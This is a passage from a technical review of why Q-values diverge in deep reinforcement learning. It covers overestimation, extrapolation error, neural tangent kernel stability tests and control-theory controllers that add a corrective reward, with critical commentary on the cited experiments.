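None of the failed runs reached a non-finite number, so in this report's terms they inflated. The program stopped them, so it is unknown whether they would have recovered. Four Ant runs that escaped the limit continued to 200,000 steps. Their average Q-values peaked at 8,000 to 70,000, then fell below 400, and three of the four were rising again at the end. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence, particularly as many of the Atari runs recovered from values above a million.

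Bu and colleagues also ran a pilot with DQN itself on a miniature version of the game Breakout. None of the 172 standard runs failed, and the largest recorded Q-value was 87.3. This is only weak evidence that DQN is stable, because in most of the runs the delayed copy never refreshed before training ended, so the learner never bootstrapped from its own updated estimates.

### Taking the maximum of noisy values

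Overestimation compounds because each target includes the previous overestimate. Suppose taking the maximum over noisy estimates adds an error b at every state, and training never averages the noise away. The error in a state's value is then γ times the sum of b and the next state's error. If both states have the same error, that error is γb/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.1 per maximum builds up to 9.9.

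That error is large but bounded. For values to reach the millions, something else must amplify it, such as updates that also change the next state's value.

The four Atari targets help separate the two effects. Inverse double Q-learning reduces the bias of the maximum but still bootstraps from the network it is updating, and it cut the inflation rate from 61% to 33%. Target Q-learning keeps the maximum but bootstraps from the delayed copy, and it cut the rate further. In those experiments, the moving target contributed more to the inflation than the maximum did. The comparison may understate the effect of overestimation, though, because a delayed copy only partly corrects the bias of the maximum.

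### Actions missing from the data

A network can give wrong values to actions missing from its data, a problem called extrapolation error. This error is hardest to correct in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed log of past behaviour. An agent that gathers its own experience will eventually try an overvalued action and collect a low reward, which corrects the estimate, but an offline learner cannot try the action.

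Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, showed why ordinary networks make divergence worse. They computed the kernel of a two-layer network with ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to 0. When an update changed the output at (0.1, 0.2), the output at (4, 4) changed about 4.5 times as much. Far from the data, such a network is nearly linear, so the effect of an update keeps growing with distance.

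In robot control the action is one of the network's inputs, so an extreme action can act like state 2 in the one-weight example once it becomes the best next action. Yue and colleagues call the resulting loop self-excitation. In their runs, the chosen actions moved to the edge of the allowed range as the values diverged.

Complete recordings give some protection against divergence. If the log also contains the step taken from the next state, training on that step pulls the next state's value back towards a realistic one, much as on-policy data does. One experiment removed this protection by keeping only a random 10% or 1% of the individual transitions in nine robot datasets. At 1%, every existing method tested showed runaway values and scored between 50 and 150 points in total over the nine tasks, or about 6 to 17 per task. On the full data, the best methods average above 90 points per task.

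### Learning too much from too little data

Gathering experience is slow, so researchers reuse it by making many updates per step. With too many updates, agents stop improving, and one explanation is that the network loses plasticity, the ability to fit new targets. As evidence, researchers cite dormant units, which output almost nothing for any input, and a falling number of independent features in the last hidden layer. This too can form a loop, because a network that has adapted too closely to old data learns slowly from new data, so the policy stays poor and keeps collecting poor data.

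Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, tested a version of this idea called the primacy bias, according to which agents overfit their first experiences and cannot recover. They collected 1,000 random samples on a simple control task, made up to 100,000 updates on those samples alone, and then resumed normal training. The Q-values on these samples were far too high, and more updates made them higher still, whereas overfitting alone would have left them accurate. Many runs eventually learned once new data had brought the values down, but this took a long time. Some remained stuck with few independent features.

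The team traced the start of the inflation to actions absent from the recorded data. Adding a penalty that kept the actor close to the recorded actions reduced the inflation but did not eliminate it. The algorithm already used the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard guard against overestimation, but the values still diverged. The team suspects that the optimiser, Adam, worsened the problem by carrying momentum from past gradients into later steps, though they consider their evidence for this preliminary.

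Values also diverged without the artificial start, at unpredictable points throughout training on a humanoid running task with 32 updates per step.

Bu and colleagues separated dormant units from inflation more directly. On the HalfCheetah task, critics with over three quarters of their units dormant kept learning and never failed. On Walker2d and Ant, the share of dormant units at step 15,000 predicted which runs would later fail no better than chance. Dormancy may still hurt performance. Periodically resetting the HalfCheetah critics to fresh weights raised the median return at 60,000 steps from 506 to 1,229, though a reset changes much more than the dormant units. The number of independent features is harder to separate from inflation, because it fell at about the same time as the values rose.

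### A loop that starts with a reward

In Atari, the network takes only the screen as input, turns it into a list of features, and uses those features to compute a separate output for each action. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop specific to this design, which they call the self-reinforcing trap.

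Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward of 1 and arrives at s′. The screens at s and s′ look almost alike, so an update that raises Q(s,a) also raises Q(s′,a). The other actions have separate outputs, so their values at s′ change much less. After enough replays of this transition, a has the highest estimated value at s′, even if another action is better. The target is then 1 + γQ(s′,a), which rises each time an update raises Q(s,a).

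If the two values move exactly together, each round of training replaces Q with r + γQ, so Q converges to r/(1−γ). For r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate reaches about 63 after 100 rounds and approaches 100, even if the agent can collect that reward only once and the true value is 1.

The cap holds only if the next value moves no further than the current one. If it moved 1.005 times as far, the limit would be 1/(1 − 0.99 × 1.005), or about 198. At 1.0102 times or more, there is no limit, and the trap becomes the one-weight example. Chen and colleagues' cap also equals the threshold that Van Hasselt and colleagues used for inflation, so the capped trap cannot account for any of the runs they counted as inflated.

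The direct evidence comes from the game Alien. In each training batch of 32 transitions, Chen and colleagues counted how often the action the network rated best in the next state matched the action the agent had just taken. With 18 actions, chance would give about 1.8 matches per batch (32/18). The counts stayed well above this throughout training.

However, chance is a poor baseline here because an agent moving down a corridor should usually keep going, so even a network with perfect Q-values would produce many matches. The count also includes unrewarded transitions, although the proposed mechanism applies only to rewarded ones. Comparing match rates between the two would have been a better test.

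Chen and colleagues name two further sources of instability. The first is noise in the estimates, which can do harm even when it averages zero. If the best action is truly 0.1 better than the next best and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 1, the agent picks the wrong one 47% of the time, which affects the data it collects. The second is uneven growth of weights, which they measure with the spike ratio. This is the largest absolute weight in a layer divided by the 99th percentile of the layer's weights. The ratio rose with the number of updates per step, mainly in the layers after the image-processing part of the network, and partly recovered as new data came in.

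Their algorithm counters each of these problems. For rewarded transitions, it doesn't let the target use the action the agent has just taken. It averages out noise with an ensemble of 16 networks, in which one member chooses the next action and another estimates its value. It resets any layer whose spike ratio exceeds 6, and it limits the targets to the returns found along greedy trajectories.

They tested the whole package on Atari-100K, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only 100,000 steps of experience per game. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to human play. The strongest baseline was BBF, an earlier Q-learning agent that also relies on heavy replay and resets.

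| Atari-100K | Chen and colleagues | BBF |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean (average of the middle half) | 1.070 | 1.045 |
| Median | 1.045 | 0.917 |
| Mean | 1.799 | 2.247 |
| Games above human level | 14 | 12 |

About four fifths of BBF's lead in the mean comes from two games, Breakout (371 against 233) and Boxing (83 against 25). The two methods are roughly level on interquartile mean.

On Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, the new method had an interquartile mean of 0.39 on unseen levels, compared with 0.27 for PPO. This shows that the method as a whole plays well, but it is little evidence about which instability the method fixed, because PPO learns a policy from its own fresh data and does not use Q-learning.

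The ablations, which remove or vary one component at a time, give more direct evidence about the causes. Chen and colleagues ran them on the games Alien, Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout. Banning the repeated action clearly helped on Alien but made little difference on the other three games, where the version without the ban sometimes did slightly better. Resetting spiky layers also clearly helped only on Alien. Enlarging the ensemble from 2 to 16 networks helped on more games, though the results on Breakout were uneven.

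The evidence for the reward trap therefore comes mainly from Alien, the game in which the researchers had looked for it. They suggest that Alien's frequent rewards make the trap harmful, while in games with sparser rewards a little self-reinforcement strengthens a weak signal. This is plausible, but they proposed it to fit the results and did not test it on other games with frequent rewards. The ensemble results fit the noisy-estimates explanation better, although averaging many networks tends to improve predictions whatever the cause of the errors.

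### Can the kernel predict a blow-up?

The condition that Achiam and colleagues proved is too strict to forecast a blow-up. Yue and colleagues built a sharper test from the same kernel by extending the test for a single transition to a whole dataset. Let X be the list of state-action pairs in the dataset and X\* the list of next states paired with their best actions. In each update, the list of TD errors u changes to (I + αA)u, where

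A = γK(X\*, X) − K(X, X)

If A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, the error grows. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue of A the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. In the one-weight example trained only on state 1, A is the number 1.98 − 1 = 0.98, so the error grows.

The test requires A to stay fixed, at least up to an overall scale. Yue and colleagues found that this holds late in training, though they do not know why. The best actions stop changing, and the kernel keeps its shape even while it grows.

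When agents were trained on offline robot tasks with various discount factors, Q-values eventually passed a million wherever SEEM was positive. Within a single run, SEEM rose sharply at the same time as the Q-values, so in that experiment it worked more as a diagnosis than as an advance warning.

Their most striking test predicted when training would fail. In a two-layer network, both the output and the kernel grow with the square of the weights. The error's relative growth rate is therefore proportional to the error, and under plain gradient descent the error reaches infinity in a finite number of steps, with 1/error falling in a straight line. They fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run, and it reached zero at step 605. When they continued the run, its values became non-finite at that point. The error was already growing when they fitted the line, so the test shows that the theory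 can be used to predict when a growing error will become infinite, which is easier than predicting early on whether it will start to grow.

Practical systems use Adam, which takes steps of roughly constant size however large the gradient is. The weights then grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the output of a network with L layers grows as the step count to the power L. Yue and colleagues observed the predicted cubic growth with three layers. The runs of Bu and colleagues fit the prediction loosely, in that growth was slower than exponential by the end of all 72 failed runs they checked.

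These results come from learners without a delayed copy, and the theory applies only to learners that also have no constraint on the policy. Yue and colleagues also say their analysis does not cover agents that gather new data, because new transitions keep changing the kernel.

Later work has relaxed some of these limits but has not yet tested prediction on a larger scale. *AdamO* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to Adam's momentum. With momentum, each error depends on the previous two, so the test for stability is whether the matrix that maps one pair of errors to the next has all its eigenvalues below 1 in size. With a learning rate of 0.1 and Adam's rescaling of the steps fixed at 1, a typical momentum of 0.9 slows growth in the one-weight example from 9.8% to 6.4% per update. The rescaling matters more because it changes the kernel and can make a stable case unstable.

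Qiao and colleagues checked their condition on two offline tasks. Training stabilised on the task where the largest eigenvalue stayed below 1 and diverged on the one where it exceeded 1. Two tasks are limited evidence, and the analysis holds Adam's rescaling constant, whereas during actual divergence the rescaling shrinks the steps as the gradients grow.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, extended the theory to include changing batches and temporarily frozen targets, bringing it closer to practice. Their analysis covers infinitely wide networks, whose kernel stays constant, and their experiments used a small grid world where training was stable. A constant kernel cannot produce the accelerating growth that Yue and colleagues saw, because that growth depends on the kernel growing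 with the weights.

A signal that takes much less computation may work as well, though none of these groups has compared the two. Bu and colleagues measured how fast the logarithm of the average Q-value rose between steps 5,000 and 15,000, long before the first failure at about step 33,000. The trainer computes the Q-values anyway. They scored runs by this slope, using a rule fitted on other runs. Given one run that failed by step 80,000 and one that did not, the failing run scored higher 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. But a cut-off that works on one task can fail on another. The one fitted to Ant would have stopped 57 of the 64 Walker2d runs, including 26 that never failed. With TD3, a related algorithm, the slope predicted failure no better than chance.

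## The learning error as a feedback loop

The SEEM test needs a kernel entry for every pair of transitions in a dataset. An engineer could in principle treat the errors on all those transitions as one plant, but it is hard to design a controller for thousands of quantities at once. In a 2023 control engineering journal paper, Varga and colleagues instead modelled a single transition, which leaves only two quantities.

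### From the weight update to a two-state model

For one transition from s to s′, let Q₁ = Q(s,a) be the current value and Q₂ = max Q(s′,a′) the best next value. The TD error is δ = r + γQ₂ − Q₁, and each update adds αδ∇Q₁ to the weights θ.

If the learning rate α is tiny, many small steps look like one smooth movement. Dividing the change in θ by α gives the speed of that movement:

dθ/dt = δ∇Q₁

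Mathematicians call this gradient flow. One unit of t corresponds to 1/α updates, or 20,000 at the learning rate of 0.00005 that Varga and colleagues used.

As the weights move, each Q-value changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times dθ/dt:

dQ₁/dt = (∇Q₁·∇Q₁)δ = Θ₁δ

dQ₂/dt = (∇Q₂·∇Q₁)δ = Θ₂δ

Θ₁ and Θ₂ are two entries of the kernel. Θ₁ says how fast an update moves the value it is meant to correct, and Θ₂ how fast the same update moves the next value. Writing out δ turns these into two linked linear equations:

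dQ₁/dt = −Θ₁Q₁ + γΘ₁Q₂ + Θ₁r

dQ₂/dt = −Θ₂Q₁ + γΘ₂Q₂ + Θ₂r

In control engineering, a model's states are the quantities it tracks, so this is a two-state model whose states are Q-values, not situations the agent can be in. The matrix A has rows (−Θ₁, γΘ₁) and (−Θ₂, γΘ₂). The reward is an external input, and the controllers in the next section work by adding to it.

### The eigenvalues and the error equation

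One row of A is a multiple of the other, so A has determinant 0 and one of its eigenvalues is 0. The two eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so the other one is γΘ₂ − Θ₁.

That second eigenvalue governs the TD error. With a constant reward, δ changes only because Q₂ and Q₁ change, so

dδ/dt = γΘ₂δ − Θ₁δ = −(Θ₁ − γΘ₂)δ

The error shrinks only if the current value moves faster than the discounted target. This is the continuous-time version of the earlier test for a single transition. If a delayed copy of the network supplied Q₂, then Θ₂ would be 0 between updates of that copy and the error would always shrink.

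When the reward varies, dr/dt joins the right-hand side, and every change in the reward disturbs the error.

### What the zero eigenvalue means

If Q₂ rises by 1 and Q₁ rises by γ, the TD error stays the same. Learning responds only to the TD error, so it does not correct this shift. Every pair of values with Q₁ = r + γQ₂ is an equilibrium, and these equilibria form a line.

The starting values decide where on the line learning stops, because Q₁ and Q₂ always move in the ratio Θ₁ to Θ₂. With r = 1, γ = 1, Θ₁ = 300 and Θ₂ = 240, three starting points lead to three different answers:

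| Starting Q₁ and Q₂ | Starting error | Final Q₁ and Q₂ | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 5 and 4 | 0 |
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 15 and 14 | 0 |
| 0 and 10 | 11 | 55 and 54 | 0 |

If Θ₁ > γΘ₂, the error goes to zero, but the values can stop anywhere on the line where the error is zero, including far from the true values. Varga and colleagues call the system "locally asymptotically stable" under this condition, but their own criterion requires both eigenvalues to have negative real parts, and one is always 0.

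In a real problem, other transitions help determine the values. An update on the step out of s′ corrects Q₂ directly, and a step that ends the episode has a target that contains no prediction. Where the data lacks a needed transition, the values remain undetermined. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* with a chain of states and a policy that at one point takes an action missing from the data. They trained several tables from random starting values. The tables reached a TD error of zero but still held different values, because the earlier states bootstrapped from a value that training never updated.

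The same team derived the end point for a very wide network trained on a whole dataset, and it too depends on the starting weights. They use this dependence to measure uncertainty, because the more the answers vary with the starting weights, the less the data determines them. In one test, agents had to find a door of a given colour and could refuse some tasks before starting. On the largest grid, agents that refused the tasks they were least sure about averaged a return of 6.72, compared with 3.39 for a DQN that refused at random.

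### Kernel values measured on CartPole

CartPole is a simple simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, earning a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps. Varga and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 2,500 ReLU neurons on this task, with γ = 1 and no controller, and computed the kernel during training. They set the bounds at 200 to 500 for Θ₁ and 0.8 to 1.2 times Θ₁ for Θ₂.

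At γ = 1 the second eigenvalue is simply Θ₂ − Θ₁. Take Θ₁ = 300:

- If Θ₂ = 240, the eigenvalue is −60. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − 60 × 0.00005 = 0.997, so the error halves in about 231 updates.
- If Θ₂ = 360, the eigenvalue is +60. Each update multiplies the error by 1.003, and the error doubles in about 231 updates.

Both cases lie within the measured range, which is centred on the border between stable and unstable, so the measurements don't settle whether training on CartPole is stable. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 hardly helps, since it only lowers the eigenvalue in the unstable case from +60 to +56.4. To make every point in the range stable, γ would have to be below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, which is a horizon of six steps.

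Expressing Θ₂ as a multiple of Θ₁ keeps the eigenvalue between −100 and +100. If the two could vary independently, with Θ₁ from 200 to 500 and Θ₂ from 160 to 600, the eigenvalue could lie anywhere from −340 to +400.

The kernel's definition also implies that Θ₂ can exceed Θ₁, and the error can grow, only when the agent moves to a state-action pair with a longer gradient. This is because the inner product of two gradients is at most the product of their lengths. For Θ₂ to be 360 when Θ₁ is 300, the squared length of the gradient at the next pair must be at least 360²/300 = 432. Gradients in a ReLU network tend to lengthen as the inputs get larger, so on CartPole the error is probably most likely to grow when the cart or the pole is speeding up.

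The measured lower bound on Θ₂, 0.8 times Θ₁, is puzzling. The network has a separate output for each action, and Varga and colleagues note that in very wide networks these outputs behave like independent networks. Θ₂ should therefore be close to 0, and the eigenvalue close to −Θ₁, when the best next action differs from the action just taken. This should happen often on CartPole, where balancing means switching between left and right. Perhaps the measurements compare only pairs with the same action. If so, the real plant switches between strong damping, with an eigenvalue near −300, and the much weaker effects in the two cases above.

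### Three uncertainties in one term

The two-state model is exact for one transition, a fixed kernel and infinitely small steps. Varga and colleagues put everything else into a two-by-two matrix Δ, which they add to A. They don't model how Δ changes over time and assume only that its size has a limit. It combines three sources of error:

- **Moving data.** Q₁ and Q₂ refer to a different transition at every step, so they change even when the weights do not. Varga and colleagues argue that these changes are limited if the Q-function is smooth and the learning rate low, and they assume that the changes are proportional to the Q-values.
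- **A changing kernel.** Θ₁ and Θ₂ also depend on the transition. The program could recompute them at every step, but a fixed range costs much less.
- **Exploration.** The agent sometimes acts at random, so Q₂ may not belong to the best action.

The last item looks like a mistake. Q-learning uses the best next value in its target whatever the agent does next, so a random action affects only which transition comes up for training, which is another case of moving data.

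However small the limit on Δ, some permitted Δ makes uncontrolled Q-learning unstable, even when the TD error of each transition would shrink. For example, if Δ adds 1 to each diagonal entry of A, a small change next to entries of 240 and 300, both eigenvalues rise by 1, from 0 and −60 to 1 and −59, and the system becomes unstable. Changes in Θ₁ and Θ₂ alone could never cause this instability, because the determinant of A is 0 for all values of the two. A controller looks necessary partly because the model allows Q-values to grow in proportion to their own size with no TD error driving them.

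Varga and colleagues also found that the signals in the loop change slowly. They found this by applying a Fourier transform, which separates slow oscillations from fast ones, to r, Q₁ and Q₂. They attribute the slowness to the smooth Q-function, the low learning rate and the type of reward. If the signals are slow in general, a controller only needs to handle slow changes well, so it can be simple.

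They say it holds in every environment and with every controller, but their spectra come from one CartPole run with a controller. CartPole gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the reward signal is low-frequency by design, and they report elsewhere that their controller smooths the Q-values. The loss also spiked in CartPole runs when the agent reached unfamiliar states. A game with occasional bursts of reward would be a much harder test.

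### One transition compared with many

The derivation uses t for both training progress and the agent's movement through its environment. To move to continuous time, Varga and colleagues let the gap between s and s′ shrink to zero. Taken literally, this would merge the two states, make Θ₂ equal to Θ₁ and leave both eigenvalues at 0 when γ = 1. The algebra makes sense only if the learner trains on the same transition repeatedly.

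Their agent instead trains on transitions in the order they arrive, without random replay. With one update per step, and eigenvalues between −100 and +100, a transition's TD error changes by at most half a percent before the next transition replaces it. The smooth growth and decay in the model therefore never occur in a real run. The outcome depends on how thousands of these small updates at different transitions combine, which in turn depends on kernel entries the model leaves out.

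For a whole dataset, the matrix Θ(X,X) − γΘ(X′,X) replaces Θ₁ − γΘ₂, where X is the list of state-action pairs and X′ is the list of next pairs. This is the matrix from the SEEM test with its sign reversed.

A dataset can be unstable even if each of its transitions passes the test alone. Suppose two pairs lead to the same next pair, γ is 1, and an update on either pair leaves the other unchanged. Each update moves the value of its own pair at a rate of 300δ and the shared next value at 200δ. Alone, each transition has an eigenvalue of 200 − 300 = −100. When both are trained together with equal errors, both updates push the shared next value, so it moves at 400δ, while each current value still moves at 300δ. The errors therefore grow at a rate of 400 − 300 = +100. Baird's example, in which several states lead to the same one, has a similar structure.

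The test can also be too pessimistic. The step out of state 1 in the one-weight example fails it, but w still goes to 0 if that step is rare enough in the data.

Zanger and colleagues prove convergence when the matrix Θ(X,X) − γΘ(X′,X) is positive definite. In supervised learning, the matrix is just Θ(X,X), which is positive definite under mild conditions on the network and the data. In TD learning, whether the matrix is positive definite also depends on γ and on which state-action pairs lead to which. They don't consider this a flaw in the theory, because TD learning can also diverge in practice.

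### Does the kernel stay constant?

Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant during training, provided that the errors driving the updates add up to a finite total over the whole of training. Zanger and colleagues show that this condition holds when the TD errors decay. If the errors grow, it holds over any fixed stretch of training but not indefinitely. So a constant kernel is safest to assume when the model predicts that learning will converge, which is when the learner least needs a controller. In the diverging networks that Yue and colleagues studied, the kernel grew along with the weights.

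St-Arnaud and colleagues analysed infinitely wide networks. The kernel of these networks stays constant even when the batches change, but only if transitions are deterministic. The order of the batches still affects the final Q-values. In their grid-world experiment, the loss jumped each time new data arrived and then fell back towards zero. To keep training from collapsing, they had to pause data collection while the learner trained and restart the learning-rate schedule with each new batch of experience.

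For finite networks, *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) bounds how far the gradients can drift from their starting values. The bound is proportional to the distance the weights may move divided by the square root of the network's width, so widening the network from 2,500 neurons to 10,000 would halve it. Because the formula contains an unspecified constant, we can't use it to tell whether 2,500 neurons are enough.

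Other recent work gives reasons to expect the kernel to change. The proof that it starts with full rank, meaning that updates can correct any combination of errors, assumes random starting weights. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, point out that in reinforcement learning the weights are random only at the start of training. Each time the data or the targets shift, the learner faces a new problem with weights left over from the last one. The guarantee then no longer applies, but this does not prove that the rank falls.

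*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured the kernel's rank as agents alternated between small and large rooms, and found that for every method tested, the rank rose and fell as the room size changed. A random walk in the larger room encountered fewer distinct views. On a simulated running robot, the rank depended mostly on the task. These agents did not use Q-learning, and much of the effect comes from evaluating the kernel on different inputs. But the same problem arises in the two-state model, because Θ₁ and Θ₂ change whenever the transition does.

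A constant kernel would be undesirable in a network that has to learn from images. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes the kernel's adaptation to a task as feature learning itself. Varga and colleagues chose a wide, shallow network and a low learning rate to stay close to the theory, and the state in CartPole is just four numbers. Atari networks have to learn useful features from raw pixels, so their kernels should change much more.

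Varga and colleagues also checked whether Θ₁ stayed within their measured range during training with a controller. On CartPole, it left the range of 200 to 500 in the first few episodes, when the agent explored most, and later settled inside it. Achiam and colleagues conclude from the Atari results of van Hasselt and colleagues that deep Q-learning is most prone to diverge at the start of training. A controller designed for the measured range therefore has no guarantee in the episodes when it is most likely to be needed.

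## Controllers that add a corrective reward

The two-state model has one input that a program can change at will, which is the reward. Varga and colleagues use it for their controllers. At every update the controller computes a number u from the current Q-values, and the program adds it to the TD error. The weights then move by

α(δ + u)∇Q(s,a)

instead of αδ∇Q(s,a). The environment never pays u, but the learner trains as if it did. If the real reward is 1 and u is −0.4, the target is the one that a reward of 0.6 would have given.

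The method uses neither a target network nor random replay. Without a target network, the learner bootstraps from its current weights, so u has to replace the delayed copy in keeping the gap between target and estimate from growing. The method avoids random replay because all three controllers carry something over from one transition to the next, and a running total over random draws from a buffer would not reflect the agent's current episode. When rewards are rare, Varga and colleagues suggest storing whole episodes and replaying them in order.

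The model shows why an added reward could help. Their design assumes that u moves only the current value Q₁, although in a real network it moves the next value Q₂ as well. Under that assumption the TD error obeys

dδ/dt = (γΘ₂ − Θ₁)δ − Θ₁u

In the unstable CartPole case, with Θ₁ = 300, Θ₂ = 360 and γ = 1, the right-hand side of the error equation is 60δ − 300u. Without a controller, the error grows. If the controller sets u = Kδ, the right-hand side becomes (60 − 300K)δ, and the error shrinks for every K above 0.2 because the estimate moves towards the target faster than the target moves away.

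### Choosing a gain by cost

H2 design answers the question of how large K should be by putting a price on both the error and the correction. The designer chooses a weight w for the squared error and a weight c for the squared correction, adds up the two costs over all future time, and takes the K with the lowest total. For a single quantity the answer is a formula, which here is

K = (60 + √(3600 + 90000w/c)) / 300

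If the error and the correction are penalised equally, K is 1.22 and the error decays at a rate of 306. If the correction is penalised 100 times as heavily as the error, K is 0.42 and the rate is 67.

However large the penalty on control effort, K never falls below 0.4, twice the minimum needed for stability. The loop therefore remains stable even if u has only half its modelled effect. This is a general property of such designs, and it is what Varga and colleagues mean when they call their H2 controller inherently robust up to a multiplicative uncertainty of 0.5.

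### The H2 controller

The actual H2 controller works with three quantities: Q₁, Q₂ and a running total xₑ of the tracking error

e = r + γQ̂₂ − Q₁

The error e is the TD error. The hat on Q₂ shows that the design treats it as a command from outside, like the speed a driver sets, although the program feeds in the real Q₂.

Varga and colleagues need this device because the model would otherwise be impossible to control. In the model, Q₂ changes at a rate of Θ₂δ, so the running total of δ equals the change in Q₂ divided by Θ₂. The design method requires a controller that can steer these two quantities independently, which is impossible when one determines the other.

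Control engineers remove a steady error by adding a correction based on the running total of past errors. In the earlier example, a hill takes 2 km/h off a car's speed every second, and with K = 0.5 the car settles 4 km/h below its set speed. If the controller also adds 0.1 times the accumulated error each second, the total grows while the car is too slow and settles at 20. The added term then contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 km/h per second, which offsets the hill's effect by itself, so the error is zero.

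In Q-learning, the total adds up errors from different transitions. Suppose the agent always takes the best action, γ is 1, and the weights barely change within an episode. The next value at one step is then the current value at the following step, so most terms in the sum cancel. Apart from a scale factor, the total is the reward collected so far, plus the latest next value, minus the episode's first estimate. It therefore measures whether the forecast for the whole episode has risen or fallen since the start. If the first estimate was too low, the total is positive, and it affects the update of every later transition, including those whose values were already right.

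The gains come from minimising

J = ½∫(w₁Q₁² + w₂Q₂² + w₃xₑ² + cu²)dt

The solution is a matrix version of the formula for K, called the algebraic Riccati equation, and standard software solves it. The result is a rule with three gains:

u = −k₁Q₁ − k₂Q₂ + k₃xₑ

Varga and colleagues recommend a high weight on xₑ and low weights elsewhere, because the Q-values should not be pushed towards zero and u uses no physical energy, so it needs little penalty. In their CartPole runs, however, the best result came with a high weight on Q₂. They suggest that this slowed changes in the target, much as a target network does, but continuously. That may be right, but the weight penalises the size of Q₂, not its rate of change, so it also favours small values on a task where the true ones can be as high as 200.

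The gains depend on Θ₁ and Θ₂, which differ from one transition to the next. In the single-quantity example with equal weights, K drops from 1.22 to 0.82 when Θ₂ falls from 360 to 240. The program therefore computes the two kernel entries and solves the Riccati equation again at every step, which is called gain scheduling. Each solution is optimal only for the current transition, and the design does not account for any other source of uncertainty in the model.

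Varga and colleagues also warn that learning could diverge if the kernel values form a combination that no gains can stabilise. A Θ₂ close to 0 may be one such case. In the design model, the controller affects Q₂ only through Q₁ and Θ₂, so it cannot affect Q₂ when Θ₂ = 0. Very wide networks should produce this value whenever the best action changes.

### The modified loss

Putting the rule for u into the update gives the H2 learner's loss:

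L = [r + (γ − k₂) max Q(s′,a′) − (1 + k₁)Q(s,a) + k₃xₑ]² / (2(1 + k₁))

With all gains at 0 this is the ordinary squared TD error, halved. The gains change it as follows:

- A positive k₁ makes the learner's own estimate count for more, which strengthens the pull that holds Q(s,a) back.
- A positive k₂ makes the next value count for less. The next value is the route by which errors amplify, but it also carries all information about later rewards, so this shortens the planning horizon.
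- The term k₃xₑ works as a bonus or penalty that depends on the errors of earlier transitions.
- Dividing by 1 + k₁ only tidies up. Differentiating the square produces a factor of 1 + k₁, and the division cancels it, so each step is α times the bracket times ∇Q(s,a).

The derivation holds the target, the gains and xₑ constant when taking the gradient. Holding the target constant is the usual semi-gradient approach. Varga and colleagues argue that xₑ can be held constant because it depends only on past weights.

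Suppose r = 1, γ = 1, Q(s,a) = 10 and the best next value is 9. The TD error is 0, so ordinary Q-learning would not change the weights. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.1 and xₑ = 0, the bracket is 1 + 8.1 − 11 = −1.9, so the update lowers Q(s,a). Varga and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for convergence.

### The dynamic H-infinity controller

The second design avoids computing the kernel during training. Its gains are chosen once, before learning starts, so they have to work for the whole range of kernel values and for the other disturbances included in the model's Δ term.

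Engineers guarantee stability against an unknown Δ by bounding how much a signal can grow around the loop that runs through it. Suppose Δ turns a signal of size 1 into a disturbance of at most 0.5, and the controlled system turns a disturbance of size 1 into a signal of at most 1.6. Each trip around the loop then shrinks a signal to at most 0.8 of its size, so the signal dies out for any Δ within its limit. The designer therefore looks for a controller that limits the system's H-infinity norm, which is its worst-case amplification over all frequencies.

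Varga and colleagues design the controller to keep two outputs, the tracking error and u, small despite the reward, the next value and the disturbance from Δ. The software lowers the permitted amplification from these three inputs to the outputs step by step, searching each time for a controller that stays within the limit.

Frequency weights say how much each output matters at each speed of change. They are

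W_p = 0.001 / (0.1iω + 1)

for the tracking error and

W_u = 0.01iω / ((0.1iω + 1)(0.001iω + 1))

for the correction, where ω is the frequency and i the imaginary unit. Their sizes are easier to read as numbers:

| Frequency ω | Weight on tracking error | Weight on correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.07 |

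The controller's design objective heavily penalises fast corrections but not constant ones, and it gives slow errors full weight and fast errors almost none. The controller should therefore remove slow drift and leave quick fluctuations alone, which suits the slow signals that Varga and colleagues found on CartPole.

If the weights use the model's time unit of 20,000 updates, "slow" here means very slow. A frequency of 10 is then one cycle about every 12,600 updates, or 63 full-length CartPole episodes.

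Varga and colleagues used the same W_p and W_u for all three test tasks and describe the pair as universal. The remaining weights, which set the size of the uncertainty, the reward and the next value, are constants that differ from task to task. Using the controller also requires knowing the range of the kernel in advance, which means evaluating the network on a spread of states or on transitions from an earlier run. Choosing the weights takes judgement too. Varga and colleagues defend this by arguing that control engineers have studied these choices for decades, while nobody can predict what a larger replay buffer will do.

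The finished controller is a small dynamical system:

dx_c/dt = A_c x_c + B_c y_c

u = C_c x_c + D_c y_c

Here y_c holds the three measurements Q₁, Q₂ and e, and x_c holds internal states, whose number depends on the design. The internal states let the controller respond to the history of the errors as well as to their present size. At each step the program updates x_c and computes u, which takes a few multiplications. The loss is simply

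L = ½[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) + u]²

and the gradient again ignores the dependence of u on the weights.

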